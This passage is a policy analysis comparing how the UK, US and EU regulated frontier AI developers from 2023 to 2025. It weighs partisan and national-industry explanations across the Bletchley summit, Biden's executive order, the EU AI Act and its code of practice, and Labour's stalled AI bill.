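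All this could have been grounds for a law requiring independent tests, but Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, because his government believed in innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The CBI, Britain's best-known business lobby, welcomed the decision (CBI, 2023). But in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (University of Oxford, 2023), the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt called Sunak's view of what we know about AI "overly bleak" and said that it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its risks.

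The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed a declaration, as the UK government (2023) announced. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave frontier developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but it was not binding. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which draws many people worried about extreme AI risks, rated its wording "maybe B+" and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

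On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It included the US, France, Germany, Italy, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, but not China. They agreed that the risks of new frontier models should be assessed before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that external testing took place, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called this a "landmark agreement" and thanked the companies for deepening Britain's access to their models. But governments had promised to act only within their own "locally applicable legal frameworks", and British law gave ministers no power to require a test.

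To carry out Britain's tests, Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four subjects for its first evaluations:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or build weapons
- how models might harm society, for example through bias or manipulation
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- whether a model could escape human control, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

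Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from further advances. The institute would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them. Its work required access and expertise more than legal powers, which partly explains why ministers could take the risk seriously without legislating. Britain was at level 0 of the stringency scale after the white paper, and the companies' promises of access moved it to level 1.

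By February 2024 ministers were themselves making a case for compulsory rules. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, they accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had the "least clear legal responsibilities", although their products posed some of the greatest potential risks. They also accepted that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and expected every country to need binding measures eventually. Any British duties would apply to a small number of developers, chosen by a combination of training computation and tests for dangerous capabilities. Ministers would legislate only if they doubted that all the companies would keep to voluntary measures, concluded that existing legal powers were not enough, and were confident that a law would significantly reduce risk without unduly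 dampening innovation.

According to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, an update on these plans was expected by the end of 2024. Sunak lost power in July, so nobody knows whether his government would have legislated.

### Biden's order and its defence statute

Biden also started with voluntary promises (level 1). In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also commits them to protecting unreleased models from theft, sharing information about risks with governments and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. The commitments were non-binding and covered only models more powerful than the best then available, according to JD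 Supra's *Tech giants pledge responsible AI*.

The Conservatives built on this Democratic initiative. Before the Bletchley summit, the British science secretary wrote to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. So in the summer and early autumn of 2023, a left-of-centre government and a right-wing one handled frontier developers in much the same way.

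UK and US policy diverged on 30 October, four days after Sunak's speech, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. Under section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the reports had to cover planned and current training, who owned the finished model, how the company protected it from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until official guidance on red-teaming was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on specified dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

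The duty applied, until the Commerce Department set other conditions, to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. We can use that figure to get a sense of the main threshold:

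10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent of it, the same training run would take 29 days. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. The main threshold in Biden's order was roughly five times higher, so the duty it triggered applied mostly to models that did not exist yet.

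The order rested on the Defense Production Act because a president can direct federal agencies alone but needs a statute to place duties on private companies. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and Republicans controlled the House. Passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, the Act lets presidents steer industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described how the order used the Act to make developers disclose their training and safety testing. Nicastro (2024) told a House committee that Congress had broadened the Act's definition of national defence since 1950. The order relied on the protection of critical infrastructure as well as on defence in the ordinary sense.

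This legal basis also limited what Biden could demand. Section 4.2 required companies to hand over information about their tests, but it did not require them to run any, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. The penalty for wilfully ignoring a demand for information under the Act is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The order therefore reached level 2. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

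The statute did not cover much of what concerned Democrats about AI. Biden opened the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) by listing discrimination, lost jobs and weaker competition alongside threats to national security. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, pointed out that such "societal harms" were a poor fit for a Cold War defence law. The order addressed bias and employment mostly through instructions to federal agencies. Its binding rules for frontier developers dealt with weapons, hacking and loss of control, which were also Sunak's main worries.

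Another part of Section 4.2 built on an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which Trump had signed on his last full day in office in January 2021. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This duty would fall on cloud providers, so it does not affect the American score, but it fits the security hypothesis well.

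### The belief that AI safety was bipartisan

When the White House announced the companies' commitments in July 2023, it also promised to pursue "bipartisan legislation". The promise only stated an intention, and Biden needed Republican votes in the House to pass any statute. The Senate provided better evidence that the parties agreed. In September the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. Because that body could refuse or withdraw a licence, their plan would have reached level 4, two levels above the order that Biden, a Democrat, signed the following month. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also organised private forums on AI with another Democrat and two Republicans.

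London and Washington also worked in partnership. Sunak said at Bletchley that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had both decided to set up safety institutes, so a Conservative and a Democrat were creating very similar public bodies in the same week.

But cooperation among a few senators is weak evidence about their parties, and opponents of regulation had little to object to in institutes without legal powers. After Biden imposed a duty by executive order, Trump, the main Republican candidate, promised in December 2023 to cancel the order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The second complaint makes more sense as a reaction to the order's provisions on discrimination than to its reports on biological weapons. By putting both in one document, Biden made it easier for Republicans to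 reject the security measures along with the rest.

So people at the time had good reason to think that some politicians in both parties took frontier risks seriously, but much less reason to expect the parties to agree on compulsory rules.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act predated ChatGPT and sorted AI mainly by use. For example, software that sifts job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A model that could do both jobs fit neither category. In December 2022 the Council extended some duties to general-purpose AI, and in June 2023 the Parliament proposed specific duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes.

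Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and spoke for the national governments, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models in the talks on a joint text. The talks made some early progress but ran into trouble in November, when Germany, France and Italy came out against comprehensive regulation of foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that the change could endanger the entire Act.

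The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper obtained by Euractiv (2023). They wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first, and called this "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that developers would publish technical data sheets about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. It was less clear how much of this would be compulsory. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the codes would be voluntary but would bind the companies that signed them. The plan was level 1 if companies could decline to sign, but a mild form of level 2 if every developer had to publish a data sheet.

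The governments justified this by arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. British Conservatives had made nearly the same argument in their white paper. The three governments now making it were led by Social Democrats in Germany, centrists in France and the right in Italy.

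All three countries and Mistral had joined the Bletchley session on testing about two weeks earlier. A government can consistently want companies to test their models and oppose a law requiring them to. Knowing that a government agreed about the danger was therefore little help in predicting which kind of rule it would accept.

The Commission suggested a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, respect copyright and publish a summary of the material used in training, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The deal kept only part of the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, by letting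 developers use a code of practice to show that they are meeting their legal duties until formal technical standards exist.

The threshold was another part of the bargain. At 10^25 operations it is a tenth of Biden's, and low enough to include GPT-4 on the estimate above. But it left Europe's own developers plenty of room. A common rule of thumb puts the computation used in training at

6 × parameters × tokens,

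where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. It would have needed around 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14.

That is more than a hundred times the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2, a prominent model family from the same year. The strictest duties would at first fall mainly on American companies, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and Mistral was already planning larger models.

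The Parliament passed the Act by a large cross-party majority in March 2024, and the Council adopted it in May. Its duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect in mid-2024, so the EU was still at level 1, based on the Bletchley testing agreement. However, these lawmakers are credited with the level 3 and level 4 rules that followed.

### Party or national companies

If ideology drove these choices, left-wing governments should have wanted the strictest rules. A rival explanation is that governments protect their own AI companies. The table compares the two explanations.

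| Government in late 2023 | Party | Leading developers at home | Position on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Sunak | Conservative, right | Google DeepMind, based in London but American-owned | Voluntary testing |
| US, Biden | Democrat, centre-left | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | Compulsory reports |
| Spain, Sánchez | Socialist, with a partner further left | None of comparable standing | Stricter legal duties for more powerful models |
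| France, Macron | Centrist | Mistral | Codes of conduct, no penalties at first |
| Germany, Scholz | Social Democrat, with Greens and liberals | Aleph Alpha | Codes of conduct, no penalties at first |
| Italy, Meloni | Brothers of Italy, right, with other right-wing parties | None of comparable standing | Codes of conduct, no penalties at first |

The governing party's ideology matches the positions taken by Britain, the US, Spain and Italy. It gives no clear prediction for a centrist like Macron, and it fails to predict Germany's position, because Olaf Scholz sided with Giorgia Meloni rather than with his fellow social democrat Pedro Sánchez. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in Germany's Green-run economy ministry, publicly defended the joint paper. That makes the liberal Free Democrats less likely to explain Germany's position, although they ran the digital ministry and could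 have blocked a tougher line.

National companies explain Germany's position much better. In the same month as the paper, Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million of funding, with backing from large German firms. In France, Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister. A few days after the December deal, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

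The company explanation fits other cases less well. Italy signed the paper without having a developer like Mistral to protect, and the US had more to lose from strict rules than anyone but went further than Britain. We could revise the explanation to say that governments protect challengers, which may struggle with the cost of compliance, and worry less about established leaders. The leading American companies had already promised to do much of the testing that Biden asked about, so reporting the results would have added little to their work. This version is plausible, but it is weak evidence because we could revise the explanation to fit almost any result.

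Neither account fits all six governments. In the EU dispute, the evidence of motive favours the explanation based on company influence, because observers at the time described the companies' lobbying and Macron stressed the same concern. Party may still help explain why Meloni's government joined in.

### Voluntary means and compulsory ones

Defenders of the partisan hypothesis can reasonably reply to the German case that few systems share power as widely as the EU, and that Schmidt, and Smith and Urpelainen, found that parties matter less where many actors share power. They would point instead to Sunak, a Conservative, and Biden, a Democrat, who responded within four days of each other to almost the same list of dangers, from biological weapons to AI that escapes control. Sunak chose voluntary measures, while Biden chose compulsory ones. Since they described the risk in similar terms, the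 difference lay in their willingness to put legal duties on business, which has long divided right and left.

The constraints on each leader strengthen this argument. Sunak had a Commons majority and could probably have passed a reporting law. Biden did more, even though he faced a Republican House and had to find an old statute to get around it. Sunak also gave an ideological reason for his choice when he called his reluctance to regulate a matter of principle.

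Still, the gap was only one level, and it was smaller in practice. Biden's duty applied to future models and required companies to report the results of their own tests. Sunak's arrangement was not legally binding, but it was meant to let government experts test models themselves before release. The two governments may also have disagreed more about timing than about the final goal, since the Conservatives accepted in February 2024 that binding measures would come.

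Comparing Sunak with Biden does not isolate the effect of party, because the two also had different power over AI developers. Biden could compel American developers under domestic law, while Sunak needed them to keep giving Britain access, as a Labour prime minister would have. In early 2024, when Labour led the polls, the party was indicating that it would bring in a "stronger regulatory framework" than the Conservatives', according to Baker McKenzie's *UK government confirms principles-based approach to regulating AI* (2024). Comparing the two British parties holds the country constant, but Labour was in opposition and did not yet have to bargain with the companies for access.

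## Mid-2024 to 2025: Labour takes office and the European Parliament moves right

In July 2024 the left-wing Labour Party took office in Britain, and a more right-wing European Parliament met for the first time. If governing parties decide policy, Britain's rules on frontier developers should have become stricter and any new EU rules looser. In December 2025 Britain was still at level 1, as it had been when Sunak left office. The EU had risen to level 3 under a law that the previous Parliament had passed.

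### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour promised in 2024 to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge appears in the growth chapter of its manifesto, *Kickstart economic growth*, a few lines after plans to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to data centres. In the same chapter, Labour called itself pro-business and pro-worker, and did not suggest that its AI rules might conflict with its hopes for investment.

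Peter Kyle, Labour's science spokesman in opposition, had made more specific proposals in February 2024. He proposed a statutory code that would make companies share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. He also wanted developers to report plans to train models above a certain capability and to test those models under independent oversight. Together these proposals would have taken Britain to level 3, one level above Biden's order.

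Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) mentions rumours, just before the election, that Sunak's Conservative government was also working on an AI law. Lawyers expected the law to require leading developers to submit their models for safety assessment, which they had so far done voluntarily. If the rumours were true, the parties' plans were more alike than what they told voters suggested.

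Once in office, Labour promised less than its manifesto had suggested. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024) names a bill for most of the other legislative promises, including those on bus services and a football regulator, but not for this one. Osborne Clarke noted that the press had expected an AI bill and that the briefing notes mentioned AI only twice.

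Kyle, by now science secretary, still meant to legislate. In November he told a *Financial Times* conference that a law would come the following year, Tech Monitor reported. He described its contents to MPs on 3 December, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The bill would do two things:

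- turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties
- make AISI an arm's-length body, so that no minister, including Kyle himself, could play political games with it.

The commitments came from Bletchley and from a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Kyle thought nobody could "go on TV and justify" leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. But he also reassured companies that he was "merely" putting the existing code into law and would not change the level of regulation they had already accepted.

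In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle had commissioned in his first week in office. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, and ministers backed all of them. He wanted the government to keep funding AISI, but also to preserve Britain's light regulation, which he regarded as an advantage over stricter countries.

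On 3 February, a few weeks after the plan, a minister told Parliament that the government would still "deliver on our manifesto commitment" with binding requirements (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers then delayed the bill until at least the summer, and by June Kyle was planning a broader one for the next parliamentary session, to cover copyright as well as safety. Six months earlier, he had warned MPs against a law that tried to deal with every use of AI.

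Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. That December, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked her for a yes or no on an AI bill. She said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and the chair replied, "That sounds like a no" (transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). In twelve months, ministers had gone from planning a narrow bill to planning a broad one to planning none. They had also told MPs that they would shortly consult on their proposals (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but had not done so by the end of 2025.

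### Paris and a new name for AISI

The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to the Law Gazette, 60 national governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the US gave very different public reasons for refusing, although their shared refusal made Labour appear to be following Trump. JD Vance, the American vice president, attacked excessive regulation in his speech, whereas British officials complained that the declaration had too little practical detail on global governance and avoided "harder questions around national security".

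Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doubted this explanation. He found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In July, Twycross (2025), a Labour minister, gave a fellow peer the same reason in almost the same words. The government was consistent, but that does not establish whether this was its real reason. Britain did sign separate summit agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability, so it had not turned against international cooperation on AI in general.

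On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change. But according to the same announcement, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Under Sunak, bias had been one example of the social harms the institute was supposed to evaluate.

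So a Labour government narrowed an institution the Conservatives had created, in a direction that many on the right would welcome. Kyle defended the change on practical grounds in a statement to Parliament, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI without dealing with its risks. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both governments, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The change fits the security hypothesis better than the partisan one, although it affected only the institute's priorities, not its powers.

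### Why the bill did not arrive

Ministers came closest to citing economic growth as the reason they changed course on binding rules. Kendall told MPs that growth was her "No. 1 priority", and an AI company deciding where to invest might prefer a country without a frontier AI law. But Labour already wanted growth when it promised binding rules, so growth alone cannot explain the change. Some advocates of growth were also open to legislation. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by a pro-business former Labour prime minister, accepted in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that frontier AI might need more centralised oversight, but warned that the bill would be complex to get right.

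Fear of Washington fits the timing of the delay in early 2025 better. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Britain wanted to avoid American tariffs, and it signed a technology deal with the US that September. Trump may have made ministers reluctant to publish a bill in 2025, but he cannot be the reason Labour left it out of the King's Speech in July 2024, when Biden was still president. Ministers also repeated their promise two weeks after Trump's inauguration.

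Copyright became a serious obstacle that winter. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians and writers were furious, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended an unrelated data bill to make AI companies disclose what material they had used. The bill passed in June 2025, after ministers promised a report on AI and copyright. In November a minister told the Lords that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before talks with the creative industries and Parliament finished, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Kendall expected to report by 18 March 2026.

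Even a short bill on testing, which did not need to settle who pays for training data, would have given peers another chance to attach copyright amendments. That could have made the bill slow and embarrassing to pass, which may have been enough to deter a government with dozens of other bills.

Ministers also risked losing a voluntary arrangement that was working. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025. Parliament could do little if American companies delayed a British release or released models without early tests, and Kyle's reassurances in December 2024 suggest that he knew this. Still, there is little direct evidence from 2024 or 2025 that fear of losing access caused the delay. Ministers thought they could have both a law and cooperation, and SCL described their plan to put AISI on a statutory footing as a way to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers.

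None of these explanations alone covers the whole period. The bill was a low priority in mid-2024, American pressure and copyright made it riskier in 2025, and AISI's access made the lack of a law more tolerable. Labour had the votes in the Commons but chose to use them on other things, which is difficult to explain under the partisan hypothesis.

### An opposition that did not ask for much

Labour's and the Conservatives' stated positions on AI regulation differed at the election, as we would expect if parties drive policy. Pinsent Masons (2024) contrasted the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators and voluntary testing with Labour's pledge to introduce binding rules for developers. Most of that difference disappeared after the election.

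In November 2024 Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's AI minister, argued in the Lords against new AI rules for particular sectors. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) shows that Labour's minister agreed with him and said existing regulators would handle AI in those sectors. When the action plan came out two months later, the Conservatives' main complaint, made by their science spokesman Alan Mak, was that Labour had cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by Sunak's government, not that it had failed to produce a frontier law.

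The Conservatives still thought AI needed some rules. In January 2026 Lord Colgrain, speaking for them in the Lords, called national security perhaps the most pressing problem and said that AI "needs appropriate oversight", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He also praised Sunak's commitment to thorough safety rules, but nothing in his speech would have required Labour to change its policy.

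Both parties included people who wanted more regulation. In the Lords in November 2025, one peer described the previous government's position on AI law as "wait and see" and added "so it is with this Government". He cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 72 per cent of people said that specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Another peer praised Britain for avoiding the costs of the EU's AI Act, and the Labour minister called this "an extremely good point". Asked about legislation, the minister said that regulators already covered AI in each context where people use it, the same argument the Conservatives had made in their 2023 white paper.

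Labour therefore had little to fear from the Conservatives, its main rival. They could hardly call it reckless for continuing their own policy, and they were not offering stricter rules that might attract voters worried about AI.

### A European Parliament further to the right

The European election of June 2024 changed which majorities were possible in the Parliament, though the shift was less abrupt than the one Labour's landslide brought to the Commons. The table compares the outgoing Parliament, which had passed the AI Act that March, with the new one, which first met in July.

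| Group | Share of seats before | Seats after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 5% | 46 | 6% |
| Greens and regionalists | 10% | 53 | 7% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 20% | 136 | 19% |
| Renew (liberals) | 14% | 77 | 11% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 25% | 188 | 26% |
| Three groups to the right of the EPP (two before the election) | 17% | 187 | 26% |
| No group | 9% | 33 | 5% |

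About twenty members from Hungary's Fidesz and Germany's AfD sat outside any group just before the election, so the table overstates the rise on the right by about three percentage points. Even so, the Greens and liberals lost heavily. The EPP, the Socialists and Renew still had a majority, with 401 of the 720 seats, but the EPP and the groups to its right now had one too, with 375. The EPP could therefore choose its partners issue by issue, and in November 2025 it used votes from its right to weaken rules on companies' environmental and human-rights reporting.

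Von der Leyen kept her job with votes from the centre-left, liberals and Greens, and made competitiveness the main theme of her second term. She drew on a report she had commissioned from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and Italian prime minister. In the report, published in September 2024, Draghi described a European economy falling behind the US, where companies had developed about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticised overlaps between the AI Act and data-protection law. In January 2025 the Commission set a target of cutting companies' administrative burden by at least 25 per cent, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms.

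The first AI law the EU dropped was the proposed AI Liability Directive. On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people sue for harm caused by AI, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would not have given the state power to test or block frontier models, so withdrawing it did not change the EU's place on the scale. The right was not united behind the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who was steering the directive through Parliament, objected to it.

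### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August 2025, but the code of practice that would explain how to meet them was late. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both these duties and the rules on high-risk uses. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) took this as a sign that neither industry nor the Trump administration had weakened the EU's regulatory leadership as much as some had expected. King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round-up July 2025* (2025) described it as unclear whether the Commission would later change the Act's obligations.

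The Commission published the code on 10 July. Independent experts had written it, after taking comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those whose models have systemic risk, and a company that signs it agrees to a fairly detailed procedure:

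1. It writes a safety framework, including the level of risk at which it would consider a model unacceptable.
2. It tests each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
3. It normally brings in independent evaluators as well, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.
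4. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, usually by the time of release, explaining why it judged the risks acceptable.
5. It keeps watching the model after release and reports serious incidents, within two days if the model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. In the final version, developers should still consider risks to fundamental rights, but they no longer always have to test for discrimination. AISI had moved in the same direction five months earlier under a Labour government, so a right-wing Parliament is not a very convincing explanation for the change.

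Signing the code was voluntary, but the Act's duties applied whether or not a company signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did Mistral, which had asked for a pause that same month. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. In both Britain and the EU, then, copyright met at least as much resistance as frontier safety.

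The duties took effect on 2 August, and the EU reached level 3. The new Commission had inherited them, but it deserves some credit for not stopping them, because it could have tried. In February 2025 it had proposed delaying rules on companies' sustainability reports, and Parliament approved that delay in less than six weeks.

### What the omnibus proposed to delay

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The table shows the main dates in its proposal.

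| Duty | Who mainly bears it | Date under the Act | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Companies that sell or use the software | August 2026 | Once standards are ready, and by December 2027 at the latest |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Manufacturers | August 2027 | Once standards are ready, and by August 2028 at the latest |
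| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Companies offering AI that generates content, including frontier developers | August 2026 | February 2027 for systems already on the market |
| Documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025 | No delay |
| Testing, security and incident reporting for models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | August 2025 | No delay |
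| Commission's power to enforce the rules on models | Model developers | August 2026 | No delay |

Frontier developers would get a few extra months to mark their chatbots' output, but they would still have to test their models and report serious incidents. The Commission even proposed giving its AI Office more power, by having it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Draghi had made a similar distinction in September, when he called for a pause in the high-risk rules but thought that the code of practice had helped to clarify developers' responsibilities.

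This is hard to explain if a move to the right simply weakens regulation. The Commission was willing to relax AI rules, but it left alone those that mostly affected a few American firms and started with those that affected thousands of ordinary European ones. It also had a practical reason to start there, because the technical standards were late.

Pressure for delay had also come from national governments.

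| Country | Leader and party | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Ulf Kristersson, centre-right Moderates | Asked in June for a pause, because the standards were missing |
| Czechia | Petr Fiala, right-wing Civic Democrats | Supported a postponement |
| Poland | Donald Tusk, centre-right, in a broad coalition | Open to a delay if standards were late; the New Left ran the digital ministry |
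| Germany | Friedrich Merz, Christian Democrat, with the Social Democrats | Called in November for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules |
| France | Emmanuel Macron, centrist | Made the same call jointly with Merz |

None of these five leaders comes from the left, which is weak support for the partisan hypothesis. Social democrats led only a few EU governments by 2025, among them Spain and Denmark, so almost any group of EU leaders would have leaned right, whatever policy they wanted. Germany is more informative because it pushed Brussels for lighter rules on industry under chancellors from different parties. Scholz, a Social Democrat, resisted binding rules on foundation models in 2023. Merz, who took over in May 2025, also wanted lighter AI regulation, but for high-risk uses.

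### London and Brussels compared

If we credit each rule to the lawmakers who adopted it, neither the Labour government nor the new European Parliament had changed the stringency of frontier regulation by the end of 2025. The rules in force in Britain stayed at level 1 after it moved left, while those in the EU went from level 1 to level 3 after it moved right. That pattern is the opposite of what the partisan hypothesis predicts, but the EU had adopted its stricter rules under the previous Parliament.

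Much of the difference comes from where Britain and the EU started. Labour had to pass a law to make Britain stricter, so every delay kept the country at level 1. The EU already had a law with dates for it to take effect, so opponents of the frontier duties needed new legislation to undo them. That was hard because it required agreement from the same veto players that had made the AI Act difficult to pass in 2023.

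That protection was not absolute, since the EU had quickly delayed its sustainability rules when it wanted to. The Commission and the larger governments seem to have decided that the frontier duties were less worth contesting than other rules, perhaps because most of the leading developers had already agreed to a code for meeting them.

Neither case refutes the partisan hypothesis yet. Schmitt and Zohlnhöfer saw party effects appear after a full term in government, and Labour was still well short of that. In the EU, the hypothesis predicted slightly looser new laws, and the omnibus was looser for most of the companies it affected. Parliament had not voted on the omnibus by the end of 2025. When the EU adopted it in May 2026, the frontier duties were still in place.

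## 2025: what changed when Trump replaced Biden

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which contained the only federal duty on frontier developers. This moved the US from level 2 to level 1 of the stringency scale. Trump could do this alone, whereas a new government in Britain or the EU had to pass a law to change the rules on frontier developers.

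The change from Biden to Trump is the clearest before-and-after case in the three systems. Revoking an executive order takes no vote in Congress, so the Republican gain in the Senate that month did not affect the repeal. Technical progress is not a plausible cause either, because Trump had promised the repeal 13 months earlier. As the partisan hypothesis predicted, executive orders became looser under a Republican, but Trump kept more of Biden's work than his speeches suggested.

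### What happened to Biden's instruments

| Biden's instrument | What the Trump administration did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs and safety-test results (October 2023) | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Repealed |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 | Renamed, with narrower priorities |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (August 2024) | Went on testing both companies' models | Kept |
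| AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and model weights (January 2025) | Stopped enforcing it in May 2025 | Still law, but not enforced |
| Near-ban on selling advanced chips to China | Allowed some sales, announced in December 2025 | Loosened |

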